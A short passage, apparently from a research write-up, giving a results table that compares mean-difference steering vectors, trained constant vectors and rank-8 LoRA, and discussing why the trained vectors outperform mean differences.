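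| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean difference, added at every layer | 0.207 |
| Trained constant vector at every layer | 0.867 |
| Rank-8 LoRA | 0.914 |

LoRA's lead over the trained vectors is statistically clear (95% interval 0.021 to 0.072) but only about 5%. The gap between the trained vectors and the mean differences is much larger, and input dependence can't explain it because both are constant vectors. Mean differences steered badly here, even with the strength tuned. The trained vectors performed better, but they don't benefit from the cancellation because they aren't produced by subtraction.
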